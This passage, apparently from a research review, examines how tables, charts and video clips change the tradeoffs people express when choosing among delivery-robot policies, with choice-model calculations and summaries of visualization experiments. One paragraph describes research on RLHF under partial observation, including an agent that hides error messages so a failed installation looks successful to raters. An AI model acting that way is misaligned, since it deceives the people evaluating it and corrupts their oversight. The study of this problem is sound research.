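| | Picks A over B | Picks A over C | Fitted a | Fitted b | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 52% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Changed priorities | 60% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Halved sensitivity | 46% | 51% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| No near-collisions seen | 77% | 65% | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

### Mistaking ignorance for indifference

The fitted rate of 0 is wrong, because the person would still give up 1.67 minutes to avoid a near-collision. A learning algorithm that assumes they know the true scores infers that they don't care about near-collisions at all. It would therefore rate a robot with 9 minutes and 40 near-collisions above Robot A, with a penalty of 2.7 against 3. Under the person's actual weights, the penalties are 22.7 and 5.

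Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this error for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system is trained on people's comparisons of samples of its behaviour. In their model, raters see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and choose by the value they expect. An algorithm that assumes raters see everything learns how good the behaviour looks to them. They prove that if the trained policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best to raters, the trained policy has at least one of two faults relative to the optimal one. Either it leads raters to overrate it by more, or it gives up real value so that raters underrate it less. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Their example of the first fault is a software agent that suppresses error messages, so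 that a failed installation leaves a clean log. A camera angle that hides a robot's failures could have the same effect.

Telling the algorithm what raters could see is sometimes enough, but it cannot restore information that the choices never contained. In four small simulated cases, Lang and colleagues' standard learner never found the best policy, while a learner with a correct model of the raters' beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. If the algorithm is told that people saw no difference in near-collisions, it can calculate from the 77% that 4a = 1.2 and so a = 0.3, but b drops out of the equation and could have any value. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews the general result that choices do not determine both preferences and beliefs without further restrictions.

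Partial blindness is harder to spot because it can look like a change in priorities. Suppose a chart draws near-collisions so faintly that the baseline person registers only half of the gap, 1.5 instead of 3. They pick A over B 61% of the time and A over C 59% of the time, almost exactly as they would if their priorities had changed. Adding more pairs wouldn't help, because registering half of every gap affects choices the same way as halving the weight on near-collisions. So noise leaves the tradeoff rate unchanged only if it affects both objectives equally.

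Xing (2026) models a similar ambiguity in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. A comparison can come out near 50–50 because the options are close in value, or because the difference between them is large but hard to notice. Xing multiplies the difference in value by an attention term that can vary from pair to pair, and adds a default term for influences such as order, format and salience. If attention is the same for every pair, it only rescales the scores. If it varies, fitting one score per option can rank the second-best option first even when a majority picks the better option in every pair. This can happen when the second-best option beats the worst by an obvious margin, while the best option's advantages over both are hard to see. Value, attention and defaults can't be separated from the answers alone.

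### How many clips it takes

People who watch a handful of clips will often see no near-collisions. Suppose that each delivery has at most one near-collision, that near-collisions are independent of one another, and that a researcher picks clips at random. Five clips of Robot A contain no near-collision with probability 0.96⁵, or 82%, and five clips of Robot B with probability 0.99⁵, or 95%. The chance that all ten clips contain none is 78%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one near-collision, a person has to watch 74 clips of Robot A, or 299 of Robot B.

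People who do see a near-collision are also misinformed. One near-collision in five clips suggests a rate of 20 per 100. Someone who sees one from Robot A and none from Robot B, and takes those rates at face value, puts A's cost at 13 and B's at 4.2, and will almost never pick A. If everyone has the baseline weights and takes their clips at face value, 64% pick A, averaged over all the sets of clips they might see, compared with 43% of those who read the table. This gap is larger than the one that changed priorities produced above, even though the perceived near-collision rates are right on average and nobody's priorities differ between the two formats.

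That calculation assumes that viewers treat a sample as the truth. Real viewers probably suspect that uneventful clips don't prove a robot is safe, but if they doubt both robots equally, they still see no difference in safety between them.

### People with different weights

Most studies have one or a few answers from each of many people, and researchers often fit a single a and b to all of them. Both rules about noise can then fail. Suppose that 60% of people have a = 0.25 and b = 1, so that avoiding a near-collision is worth 4 minutes to them, and that the other 40% care only about speed, with a = 1 and b = 0. The safety-minded people pick A 12% of the time and the others pick it 98% of the time, so A's overall share is 46%. If everyone's sensitivity is halved, those figures become 27% and 88%, and A's overall share rises to 51%. The majority switches from B to A even though no one's priorities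 have changed.

The fitted tradeoff rate also falls, from 1.9 to 1.2 minutes per near-collision, because the pool splits evenly when Robot B takes 15.6 minutes before the change and 13.6 minutes afterwards. The true rates in the pool are 4 and 0 throughout, so neither fitted rate is close to anyone's actual rate.

Averages are misleading here because noise has less effect on people with strong preferences. People also differ in how noisy their choices are. In perceptual comparison data that Xing analysed, how steeply choices followed the true difference varied sixfold between evaluators.

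With several answers per person, a researcher can fit a *latent class* model, which sorts people into groups and estimates each group's size and its values of a and b. Hess shows that such a model gives the same tradeoff rates whether the researcher estimates the weights and then divides, or estimates the rates directly. The choice does matter in models where weights vary smoothly across people. Treating a and b as unrelated implies that people who mind minutes more have a lower rate on average, while treating a and the rate as unrelated implies that they also mind near-collisions more. Hess warns that a wrong assumption biases the estimated spread of rates. The rate is also unreliable for a group that barely minds minutes, because dividing by an a near zero gives a huge number.

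### A design that separates the causes

An experiment that separates the three causes would use the same robots in every format and assign people to formats at random, because people who choose to watch videos may care about different things from people who choose tables. Participants would choose between two robots, placed on the left or right at random so that any general preference for the left-hand option averages out.

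Each person would see many pairs, chosen so that the time given up to avoid one near-collision ranges from well under a minute to perhaps 5 minutes. The pairs should cover the same range in every format. Hess notes that when a cost does not affect people's preferences in proportion to its size, the tradeoff rate depends on where the researcher measures it. If the table were tested with small amounts of time per near-collision avoided and the clips with large ones, people with identical preferences could therefore show different rates.

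After choosing, people would estimate each robot's delivery time and near-collisions per 100. These estimates check comprehension and supply the perceived values in the model. Asking for them before the choice would draw attention to near-collisions, perhaps more than the display does. For clips, the researcher also knows what each person saw and can enter the observed frequencies in the model, as Fox and Hadar did for gambles.

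The researcher then estimates a and b for each format twice, once with the true scores and once with the perceived ones. If b ÷ a differs between formats with the true scores but not with the perceived ones, this suggests that missing information caused the difference. If a difference remains with the perceived scores, the format has probably changed priorities. If a and b differ between formats by the same factor, only sensitivity has changed. As a check that does not rely on anyone's estimates, another group watches the clips with the true numbers printed beside them. If those people choose like the readers of the table, the clips' effect came from the information they left out.

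The pairs also have to suit the change a study is trying to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift from 43% to 60% at the 5% significance level, a study with one answer per person needs about 130 people per format. Detecting the shift from 43% to 46% that halved sensitivity produces takes about 2,800. Halved sensitivity is easier to detect when the person clearly prefers one robot. If Robot A's rival takes 11 minutes and has 1 near-collision, halved sensitivity raises the baseline person's chance of picking A from 23% to 35%, and about 210 people per format are enough to detect that. Xing shows that the number of answers needed to tell which option people value more grows with the inverse square of attention, so a format that halves sensitivity needs four times as many answers.

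None of this works well for people who use cutoffs, because a fitted tradeoff rate describes their preferences badly. Dewancker and colleagues found this problem with simulated users, even though their software is flexible enough to approximate a cutoff. After ten questions per objective, the software's rankings of new options had correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 with those of users whose preferences were weighted sums, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was about 0.3 for users who wanted to minimise one quantity subject to cutoffs on two others. Unless researchers check how well the model fits in each format, they could mistake a format that pushes people towards cutoffs for one that changes their tradeoff rate.

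### Fitting sensitivity to each type of feedback

Estimating sensitivity is the part of this design that has been tested most directly. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that learns what a person wants from three types of feedback: the person can steer the agent (a demonstration), pick the better of two runs (a comparison) or tell the agent when to stop. Earlier work had mostly used one fixed value of s for every type, often 1. Ghosal and colleagues instead asked for feedback on rewards they already knew, found the value of s that best explained the feedback, and used it to infer unknown rewards.

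They simulated this in a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour earned a different reward. The fitted s did about as well as the true one, and much better than s = 1 when the feedback was very noisy. Overestimating s did more harm than underestimating it, because the algorithm then treats ordinary slips as strong evidence of what the person prefers. Our baseline person picks robot A, the one they like less, 43% of the time, but an algorithm that assumes ten times their sensitivity predicts this only 5% of the time.

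In a study with seven people, participants gave demonstrations with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the agent kept sliding if they were slow. For comparisons they had unlimited time, a trace of each run and a count of steps on each colour. Fitting s improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the algorithm also chose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001). The effect sizes are uncertain with so few people, but the pattern matches the model's prediction that a default value of s does the most damage where people are noisiest.

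The study does not isolate the effect of a display, because these types of feedback are response formats and the screens also differed between them. It also could not have found a change in priorities. The researchers told participants how much each colour was worth, which let them measure s separately from the weights but gave participants no opportunity to express weights of their own. A study of the robots could use the same method by telling people to count each near-collision as 1.67 minutes for a block of practice choices, then estimating s in each format from those choices. That would also help to show which weight had moved, provided that people apply assigned priorities about as carefully as their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that getting someone to adopt a known reward may be difficult in practice.

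Their simulations of biased people are relevant to missing information. Fitting s helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments. It did not help when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next, because treating people as noisier does not correct their false beliefs.

Other researchers have proposed finer adjustments. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) suggests calculating s as a sum of contributions from the type of feedback, the task, the stage of training and other sources. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts s for each comparison according to how reliable the answer is likely to be. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds simulated noise to several types of feedback and calls for studies of people to find realistic values. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses separate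 probability formulas for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, but infers one reward from all of them.

A shared reward is a reasonable assumption if formats change only noise. If a format changes priorities, an algorithm that makes this assumption has to explain the change some other way. Suppose it has only the answers about Robots A and B, and 43% of readers and 60% of viewers picked A. No single pair of scores with positive sensitivities can fit both figures, because one is below 50% and the other is above it. Shejole and colleagues allow negative values of s, which they interpret as adversarial workers, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) reverses the answers of people whose fitted value is negative. Depending on which group the algorithm took as its standard, it could classify either the readers or the viewers as adversaries and reverse their answers.

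## Experiments comparing tables and charts in choices with many criteria

Most experiments that show people the same options in different displays and ask them to pick one come from research on decision support and data visualization. Participants chose among options such as portfolios or holiday packages, which is much like choosing among trained policies because there were several objectives and no option was best on all of them. The researchers mainly recorded how people searched, how long they took, how hard the task felt and whether choices matched the priorities people reported, so most of their results are only indirect evidence about stated tradeoffs.

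### Searching through a large set

A person can choose between two robots almost as soon as they have read the display, but with several hundred policies they have to search first. In an *aspiration-based* search, they tell the software what levels they would like to reach, such as 12 minutes and 2 near-collisions, and look at the options that come close. They then tighten or relax a level and look again until they are satisfied with an option.

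*An Experimental Comparison of Two Interactive Visualization Methods for Multicriteria Portfolio Selection* (Kiesling, Gettinger and colleagues, 2011) compared heat maps with parallel coordinates plots as tools for interactively choosing a portfolio, a combination of items such as projects that share a budget. People who used parallel coordinates found the method easier, thought the selection took less effort and felt less *decisional conflict*, the sense of being torn over a choice. They did not finish significantly faster, but they explored the set of Pareto-optimal portfolios more widely. How much people liked each display also depended on how they usually make decisions.

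Two years later, the same four researchers added tables to the comparison in a laboratory experiment. *A Comparison of Representations for Discrete Multi-Criteria Decision Problems* (Gettinger, Kiesling and colleagues, 2013) varied the complexity of the problem and recorded how people searched, what they thought of the process, how good their solutions were and how well they understood the problem. Participants were asked to evaluate again several weeks later. The display considerably influenced how people searched but did not appear to affect their long-term consistency. People's opinions of the process did not always match the objective measures, so asking users which display they like best is a doubtful way to choose one.

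Few experiments on displays retest people weeks later to see whether they stand by a choice once the display is gone. When people were retested, they seemed about equally likely to stand by choices made with heat maps, parallel coordinates and tables. The format could still have a large effect on what people choose, since each display could have led them to different choices that they then stuck to. People may also stand by a choice partly because they remember making it.

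Differences in search still matter because a cutoff can change the stated tradeoff, as the example of the sorted column showed, and so can the order in which a person applies several cutoffs. Take Robot A (10 minutes, 4 near-collisions per 100), Robot B (14 and 1) and Robot C (12 and 3). An owner who begins by ruling out anything slower than 12 minutes is left with A and C, and may then choose C because it is safer. If the same owner begins by ruling out anything with more than 2 near-collisions, only B is left. No single tradeoff rate explains choosing C over both of the others, because choosing it over A means accepting 2 more minutes to avoid one near-collision, while choosing it over B means refusing 1 more minute for each near-collision avoided.

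### Choice consistency and the holiday experiment

Testing whether a display helps people choose well requires a standard for a good choice, but Cibulski and Bruckner (2025) note that most decisions have no formal definition of a correct answer. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018), in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, therefore compared participants' choices with the preferences they reported.

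A simple formula captures the idea. Rescale each objective so that the best value on offer scores 1 and the worst scores 0. An option's value to a person is then

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where each x is the option's score on one objective and each w is the weight that the person reported for it, with the weights adding up to 1. The choice consistency is

(V of the chosen option − lowest V on offer) ÷ (highest V on offer − lowest V on offer).

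The measure equals 1 when people pick the option their own weights favour most, and 0 when they pick the one their weights favour least. For an owner who reports weights of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on safety, the three robots score as follows.

| | Speed score | Safety score | V | Consistency if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Robot B | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Robot C | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

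Dimara and colleagues compared parallel coordinates plots, scatterplot matrices and tables. They first trained participants, largely through spoken instruction, and gave them simple tasks in reading the displays, so that confusion about a chart would not be mistaken for a bad decision. Participants then chose holiday packages. The displays performed similarly on most measures, including consistency, but tables had a slight advantage because people decided faster with them. The researchers suggest using decision time to choose between displays that lead to equally accurate decisions. They also found signs that indirect measures of people's confidence in a choice may distinguish displays better than asking people how confident they are.

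Because participants were trained on the displays, the result suggests only that people who can already read all three choose about equally well with each. It may not hold for a robot owner who opens a parallel coordinates plot for the first time with no training. "Comparable" can also mean either that the displays work equally well or that the measure is too coarse to tell them apart, which is why Dimara and her co-authors called for more sensitive metrics.

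*Evaluating Visual Decision Support* (Cibulski et al., 2026) compared parallel coordinates with tables in a preregistered study of 548 participants. One condition repeated the earlier, simple way of asking for preferences with many more participants. The result was again inconclusive but suggested similar performance. Two other conditions let people express their preferences more fully. For instance, a richer question can capture that 10 and 11 minutes are equally fine but 14 is a nuisance, which a weight on speed can't. The first step towards richer questions seemed to make the consistency measure better at detecting differences between the displays, while the second brought no clear further benefit. The team was studying ways of asking rather than ways of displaying, and says the set-up was not designed to bring out differences between displays.

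Poor questions could hide a real difference between tables and charts. Suppose that people choose the robot they truly prefer 90% of the time with a table and 80% of the time with a chart, but that the weights they report point to their true favourite only 70% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, a choice matches the reported weights in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases with the table and 62% with the chart, so the 10-point gap shrinks to 4. If better questions raise the 70% to 90%, the figures become 82% and 74%, a gap of 8 points.

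With one choice per person, an experiment needs about 200 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the original gap, about 420 with the better questions and about 2,250 with the poor ones. If each of the 548 participants saw one display and answered one kind of question, each group had about 91 people. Graded scores and several choices per person would give groups of that size more statistical power, but two inconclusive comparisons are still weak evidence that tables and parallel coordinates plots are equally good.

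### Why equal consistency does not mean equal tradeoffs

The metric's main weakness is that the weights are also answers to a question asked in a particular format at a particular time, and adding participants would not fix this. The same person may give different weights when using a slider, dividing up a set of points or rating out of ten, just as choosing and matching produced different prices for avoiding a casualty.

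When people are asked for their weights matters if they construct their preferences while they choose, as *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice* (Cibulski, 2024) describes. Suppose an owner gives speed a weight of 0.7, then sees from a chart that 4 extra minutes would cut near-collisions by three quarters, and picks the slower Robot B. Their consistency score would be 0, even though the chart worked as a good chart should. Asking for weights after the choice could instead make consistency look too high, since people may just describe what they picked.

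The weights also depend on which options are on offer. For the baseline person in the choice model, each minute matters 0.3 and each near-collision 0.5. Robots A and B differ by 4 minutes and 3 near-collisions, which matter 1.2 and 1.5 to this person, so the right weights are 0.44 for time and 0.56 for safety. With these weights, picking B has a consistency of 1. If the options also include a reckless robot that takes 9 minutes and has 20 near-collisions per 100, the person would never choose it and still prefers B. But if they report the same weights as before, because their view of safety hasn't changed, the formula gives 0.82 to A, 0.56 to B and 0.44 to the reckless robot, and the consistency of picking B drops to 0.29.

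The right weights for the larger set would be 0.14 and 0.86, and few people would arrive at them unprompted. *Swing weighting*, in which people judge how much it matters to move each objective from its worst available value to its best, is meant to help with this. A chart showing the full range on each axis might lead people to adjust their weights where a table of the same numbers did not. The chart would then score higher on consistency even if everyone chose the same robot with both.

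Some sensible choices can never score well on consistency. An owner who wants the safest robot within a 12-minute limit should choose Robot C. But with these three robots, no pair of weights gives C a consistency above 0.5, because A or B always has a higher weighted sum. A display that leads people to use cutoffs would therefore score worse even if it got them what they wanted.

Consistency also stays the same when a display shifts people's weights and choices together, as in the earlier case of the near-collision video. Suppose 100 people see Robots A and B in a table. Sixty put more weight on safety, and 54 of them pick B. The other 40 put more weight on speed, and 36 of them pick A. Another 100 people see a chart that makes delivery times look more important. Only 30 of them put more weight on safety, and 27 of those pick B. The other 70 put more weight on speed, and 63 of them pick A.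 Consistency is 90% in both groups, but Robot B's share drops from 58% to 34%.

So the comparisons of consistency don't show whether people who saw the holidays in a table wanted a different balance of, say, price and comfort from people who saw them in a chart. Researchers who calculate consistency have already collected both the choices and the weights, so they can investigate this by comparing each separately across displays. If participants report their weights before they see any display, random assignment should make the weights match on average, so a difference in choices would point to the display. If they report their weights afterwards, a difference in the weights would itself be an effect of the display.

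### More kinds of chart and more objectives

*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022), the broadest comparison of charts, did not include tables. It tested scatterplot matrices, parallel coordinates plots, heat maps and radar charts, varying the number of options and objectives and measuring how quickly and accurately participants selected the "optimal option". Participants were faster with heat maps, but no chart had a strong advantage in accuracy.

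Dy and colleagues scored accuracy by both rank and value, and the two scores can differ. For the owner in the table above, Robot C is the second best of three, so it scores 0.5 on a rank-based measure that runs from 1 for the best option to 0 for the worst, but 0.21 on the value-based measure. The value-based score reflects how far apart the options are, which the rank-based score does not, but it depends more on the exact weights.

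Their more interesting result for tradeoffs is that people seemed to consider only a limited number of objectives. Someone who reaches that limit gives the remaining objectives no weight, like the viewer in the choice model who saw no near-collisions and so had a fitted tradeoff rate of 0. If people ignore the objectives in the last columns of a heat map or on the right-hand axes of a parallel coordinates plot, the order the designer chose would partly determine the tradeoff. The experiment did not establish which objectives people ignore, but studying this seems a more promising way to find format effects than comparing the average accuracy of each chart.

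The evidence on complexity is less settled. In one version of their abstract, Dy and colleagues state that accuracy improved when people saw fewer options and considered fewer objectives. In another, they report only mixed evidence that a chart's complexity affects performance. In both, they report that people who often use charts did better, though in one they specify that these people were faster. A format effect measured on novices may therefore shrink with practice.

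Heat maps were fast in the later study, but people in the portfolio experiment found them harder to use than parallel coordinates and finished no sooner with them. The tasks may explain the difference, because participants in the portfolio experiment worked through a set of options interactively, while those in the later study had to find the best option shown. People may be able to scan a heat map quickly for the best row but find it tiring to navigate.

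One experiment did find a chart better than a table. *Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective Decision Aids* (Taieb-Maimon, Limonad and colleagues, 2013) introduced a test of how well a display helps people understand the tradeoffs between objectives, which the researchers treat as a stand-in for sensible choices. They compared a plain table with parallel coordinates and with an adapted *self-organising map*, which places similar options near each other on a flat surface. Parallel coordinates were more effective than the table, but the researchers don't claim this for the map. These maps compress many objectives into two dimensions, so a viewer can't read every value of every option from them.

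This need not contradict the holiday experiment, because understanding how objectives trade off across a whole set is different from choosing in line with one's weights. The result also agrees with the theory of cognitive fit, as does the finding by Kanjanabose (2015) that tables are better than scatterplots or parallel coordinates for looking up single values. Like other tests of understanding, the experiment does not show whether people would then ask for a different balance between objectives.

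### Engineers and agronomists at work

Participants in laboratory experiments have little at stake when they choose a holiday. Field evaluations lack the controlled comparison, but their participants have real decisions to make.

For *PAVED*, Cibulski, Mitterhofer and colleagues (2020) worked for a year and a half with engineers who design electric motors. One project was a 700-watt motor for a vehicle's engine-cooling fan. After simulating many designs, the engineers' optimisation software returned 359, scored on length, cost, power loss, maximum current and torque ripple (unevenness in the turning force). The software had compared designs only within each of four combinations of magnet material and number of magnets, so a listed design from one combination could still dominate one from another.

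The engineers already used an interactive scatterplot matrix. The team's first prototype built on this with a single scatterplot whose points could expand into small circular bar charts for the remaining criteria. They dropped it partly because they thought the two criteria on the axes looked like the most important ones, which is plausible, but nobody measured it. They replaced the scatterplot with a parallel coordinates plot that draws every criterion in the same way and marks the better end of each axis with a small triangle.

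To narrow the set, an engineer drags a handle along an axis, always from the bad end, and the tool removes every design with a worse value. The team chose this kind of cutoff because their main expert already eliminated designs one criterion at a time. The cutoff also makes engineers less likely to weigh one criterion against another. A researcher who tried to infer a tradeoff rate from their final picks would face the problems that cutoffs cause for choice models.

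Five engineers who had not helped design the tool each spent an hour with it, following a set walk-through and thinking aloud. They preferred scatterplots for steering the optimiser but liked parallel coordinates for the final choice. One also preferred scatterplots for looking at two criteria at a time. Some wanted a table that responded to the same filters, and one suggested showing scatterplots and parallel coordinates side by side. They had no interest in software that would highlight the next best design. They and three engineers from another field gave the tool an average score of 89.4 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 is typical. The lowest marks were for how often they expected to use it.

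Four years later, in *Revisiting PAVED*, Cibulski and May (2024) invited all 15 engineers the tool was meant for to take a survey. Of the ten who answered, six had chosen to use the tool, and three said they still used it at work. Two of the four who had not used it hadn't known it existed. Four users rated its usability at 86.9, but people who keep using a tool tend to like it, so that score is weak evidence of what the others thought. The adoption figures are better evidence, since the engineers were free to use whatever they found helpful. They show that a parallel coordinates plot can be useful in real decisions, including when engineers justify a design to a customer.

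In *An Exploratory Study on Visual Exploration of Model Simulations*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2019) had 12 people, four of whom co-wrote the paper, explore Pareto-optimal results in a scatterplot matrix on a large touchscreen. In two sessions, experts looked for ways to ferment wine that would produce more aroma with less energy. In the other two, they looked for ways to fertilise wheat that would raise the yield and lose less nitrogen to the environment. The researchers filmed 494 minutes of discussion and divided it into 70 stretches, each following one line of enquiry. The group refined an earlier question in 30 of these and started a new one in 17.

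Participants revised their objectives as they worked. In the first wheat session, protein content was an objective, but an agronomist said it did not need to be one: "I just don't want it to be less than 11.5". Nitrogen loss mattered most to her. The second wheat session dropped protein as an objective and added the amount of nitrogen applied. A wine expert comparing two temperature strategies that gave the same mix of aromas said the aim was "not necessarily to reach the max". A single set of weights collected at the start would have misdescribed both experts' priorities by the end.

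The wine experts also changed the display. In their second session, nearly three quarters of the scatterplots they looked at had an axis that combined several measures, often a weighted mix of aromas, compared with about 6% in the second wheat session. People who can build their own axes are partly choosing their own format, which makes it harder to tell what effect the original one had.

One participant raised a problem that applies to any display of Pareto-optimal options. Quantities that looked closely related on the screen might not be related in reality, because the optimiser had already removed the worse results. Among all possible robots, slow ones may be just as likely to hit things as fast ones. Once the software discards every dominated robot, the remaining ones can differ only by being better on one objective and worse on another, so a viewer may conclude that safer robots are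 always slower. The participant suggested drawing the discarded results behind the optimal ones. An experiment could test whether this changes the tradeoffs people accept.

In both field projects, real users moved between cutoffs and weights and changed their objectives midway, which laboratory tasks with fixed attributes tend to rule out. But nobody chose from the same set in two formats, so neither project can show that another display would have led to a different motor or fertiliser plan. The motor engineers could supply this comparison, since they have both scatterplots and parallel coordinates for the same designs. Half could choose a design using scatterplots and then choose again using parallel coordinates, and the other half could do the reverse. With 15 engineers, only a very large shift would be detectable.

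## Experiments in which chart design changed the option chosen

Researchers can test more directly whether a display changes the tradeoffs people state by keeping the options the same, changing one feature of the display, and recording which option people pick. Several teams have done this with colour, axis length, and extra options that nobody should want.

### Swing weighting and the choice of a hotel

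In a 2021 online experiment, 153 people chose a holiday hotel from a chart of 50. The hotels differed in price, distance from the city centre, and ratings for cleanliness, service and breakfast.

The experimenters first measured each person's weights by swing weighting. Participants started from an imaginary hotel with the worst value on every criterion, which scored 0. They then compared five other imaginary hotels, each with the best value on one criterion and the worst on the other four. They gave 100 to the one they liked most and rated the rest relative to it. In the experimenters' example, a participant gives 100 to the most central hotel, 85 to the cheapest, and 75, 60 and 40 to the others. Each weight is the hotel's rating divided by the total of 360, so price gets 85 ÷ 360 = 0.24 and distance gets 100 ÷ 360 = 0.28.

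These weights take account of how much the hotels differ, unlike the 0-to-10 importance ratings in the 2018 comparison of holiday packages. With the two delivery robots, the imaginary robots would be (10, 4) and (14, 1), which are A and B themselves. The baseline person from the choice model minds the 4-minute difference 0.8 times as much as the difference of 3 near-collisions, so they would give 100 to B and 80 to A. Those scores give the right weights, 0.56 for safety and 0.44 for time.

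Each participant then chose one hotel in Berlin with a parallel coordinates plot and one in London with a scatterplot matrix, in either order. A third saw plain yellow charts, another third saw the hotels' values on their own top criterion in blue, and the rest saw that criterion's axis at double length. The experimenters dropped 20 people who spent under 20 seconds on either choice, leaving 133.

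Consistency was the chosen hotel's weighted score divided by the highest weighted score on offer. A second measure was the chosen hotel's score on the person's top criterion alone, scaled from 0 for the worst value on offer to 1 for the best. For example, a hotel 0.8 km from the centre scores 0.95 if the hotels range from 0.1 to 13.2 km.

In the parallel coordinates plot, showing people their top criterion in blue raised their average consistency to nearly 0.8, which was 0.135 higher than with the plain plot (the 95% interval starts at 0.043). The hotels they chose also scored 0.092 higher on that criterion, though the interval starts at only 0.002. They made 65% of their clicks near the criterion's axis, against 47% with the plain plot, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Doubling the axis did little for consistency, and neither treatment had a noticeable effect in the scatterplot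 matrix.

The experimenters suspect that the matrix made people think harder, which outweighed the effect of the colour. People took 123 seconds on average with the matrix, against 89 with the parallel coordinates plot, and found the matrix harder to understand. A simpler explanation may be that the blue stood out less in the matrix because it covered much more of the screen. With five criteria, 8 of the matrix's 20 plots involve any given one. People were also more consistent with parallel coordinates overall, but the hotels may explain some of that difference, because the Berlin hotels always appeared in one chart and the London hotels in the other.

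The top criterion accounts for little of the gain in consistency. For someone with a weight of 0.28 on distance, whose best available hotel has a weighted score of 0.8, choosing a hotel that does 0.092 better on distance raises consistency by only 0.28 × 0.092 ÷ 0.8 = 0.03. Most of the 0.135 gain must have come from the other four criteria, or from chance differences between groups of about 45 people. The blue axis may have given people a place to start among the 50 lines, or hotels that do well on one rating may tend to do well on the others. Either way, the colour does not seem to have made people favour one criterion at the expense of the rest.

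### Colouring a criterion the person does not favour

The experimenters found no adverse effects and recommend emphasising the user's preferred criterion. But their software coloured only the criterion that the person had already put first, where extra attention is most likely to help. Colouring a different criterion might have the opposite effect.

Suppose that in the choice model, as in the salience example, the attribute that stands out less loses 30% of its weight (again an invented figure). The baseline person values Robot B slightly more than Robot A.

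| What the designer colours | Picks B | Tradeoff rate, in minutes per near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 1.7 |
| Near-collisions | 66% | 2.4 |
| Minutes | 46% | 1.2 |

Colouring a measure makes this person's choice depend more on that measure. A researcher who coloured only near-collisions would therefore report that colour helps them choose in line with their weights, while one who coloured only minutes would report that it makes them choose against their weights.

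An experiment could colour a criterion at random to test why colour affects choices. If people chose hotels that did better on whichever criterion was blue, colour would be changing the tradeoff, whereas if their choices became more consistent regardless of which criterion was blue, colour would mainly be helping them read the chart. The hotel experiment did not include this condition, and the experimenters knew of no earlier work on salience and the quality of choices with several criteria.

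The closest evidence comes from studies that emphasised whole options. Milosavljevic and colleagues found in 2012 that visual salience influenced fast choices more than preferences did, especially when people had only weak preferences among the options. Lohse found in 1997 that people choosing a business from a telephone directory looked at colour advertisements 21% longer than at plain ones. These results suggest that emphasis can affect people even when it does not match what they want, though brightening one option is different from colouring one objective across all options.

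A tool for choosing policies will rarely know in advance which objective matters most to its user. If it always draws near-collisions in red, it emphasises safety to every user, including those who would have put speed first.

### The same decoy in five formats

Suppose people can also choose a third robot, which takes 11 minutes and has 5 near-collisions per 100 deliveries. Robot A dominates it, but Robot B does not, because B is slower. Nobody should pick the third robot, but adding a *decoy* like it often draws people towards the option that dominates it, which researchers call the *target*. They call the other option the *competitor* and the shift the *attraction effect* or decoy effect.

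Jeong and colleagues tested whether a decoy's effect on choices depends on the display. About 470 people online each made four everyday purchases, such as a magazine subscription. For the magazine, they could pay $59 for 21 issues (the competitor) or $125 for 52 (the target). Anyone who picks the target is willing to pay at least $66 for 31 more issues, or about $2.13 each. Half the participants also saw a decoy, 42 issues for $125. Each person saw only one of five formats: a table, bars pointing the same way, bars pointing in opposite directions for price and quantity, a scatterplot, or a parallel coordinates plot.

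Across all formats, the decoy raised the target's share from 53.8% to 64.8%. The second figure excludes the roughly 9% of people shown the decoy who chose it. With them included, the share rises only to about 59%. Excluding them is reasonable because they had accepted the higher price and would probably have bought the target otherwise.

The effect in each format, again without the people who picked the decoy, was as follows.

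| Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy | Change in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 55% | 76% | +21 | < 0.001 |
| One-sided bars | 56% | 65% | +9 | 0.077 |
| Two-sided bars | 58% | 62% | +4 | 0.390 |
| Scatterplot | 48% | 61% | +12 | 0.020 |
| Parallel coordinates | 50% | 60% | +11 | 0.039 |

Jeong and colleagues conclude that bar charts are effective against the decoy effect, because the effect was significant in the other three formats but not in the two with bars. That conclusion requires a test of the difference between formats, which they do not report. The effects for one-sided bars and parallel coordinates differ by only 2 points, even though their p-values fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

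The published percentages allow a rough significance test. The largest gap, 17 points between the table and the two-sided bars, has a p-value of about 0.02. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because this is the largest of ten possible gaps and the calculation treats each person's four choices as if four different people had made them. A single test of whether the effect varies at all among the five formats gives a p-value of about 0.2. Tables may well be more vulnerable to decoys than charts are, but these data provide very little evidence about which chart is best.

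The researchers' explanation for the result with the bars is plausible. Many participants said they had worked out the price per unit, and one described doing so by comparing the lengths of the coloured bars. But the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the result. They had expected parallel coordinates to work best, because the slope of a line also reflects the price per unit.

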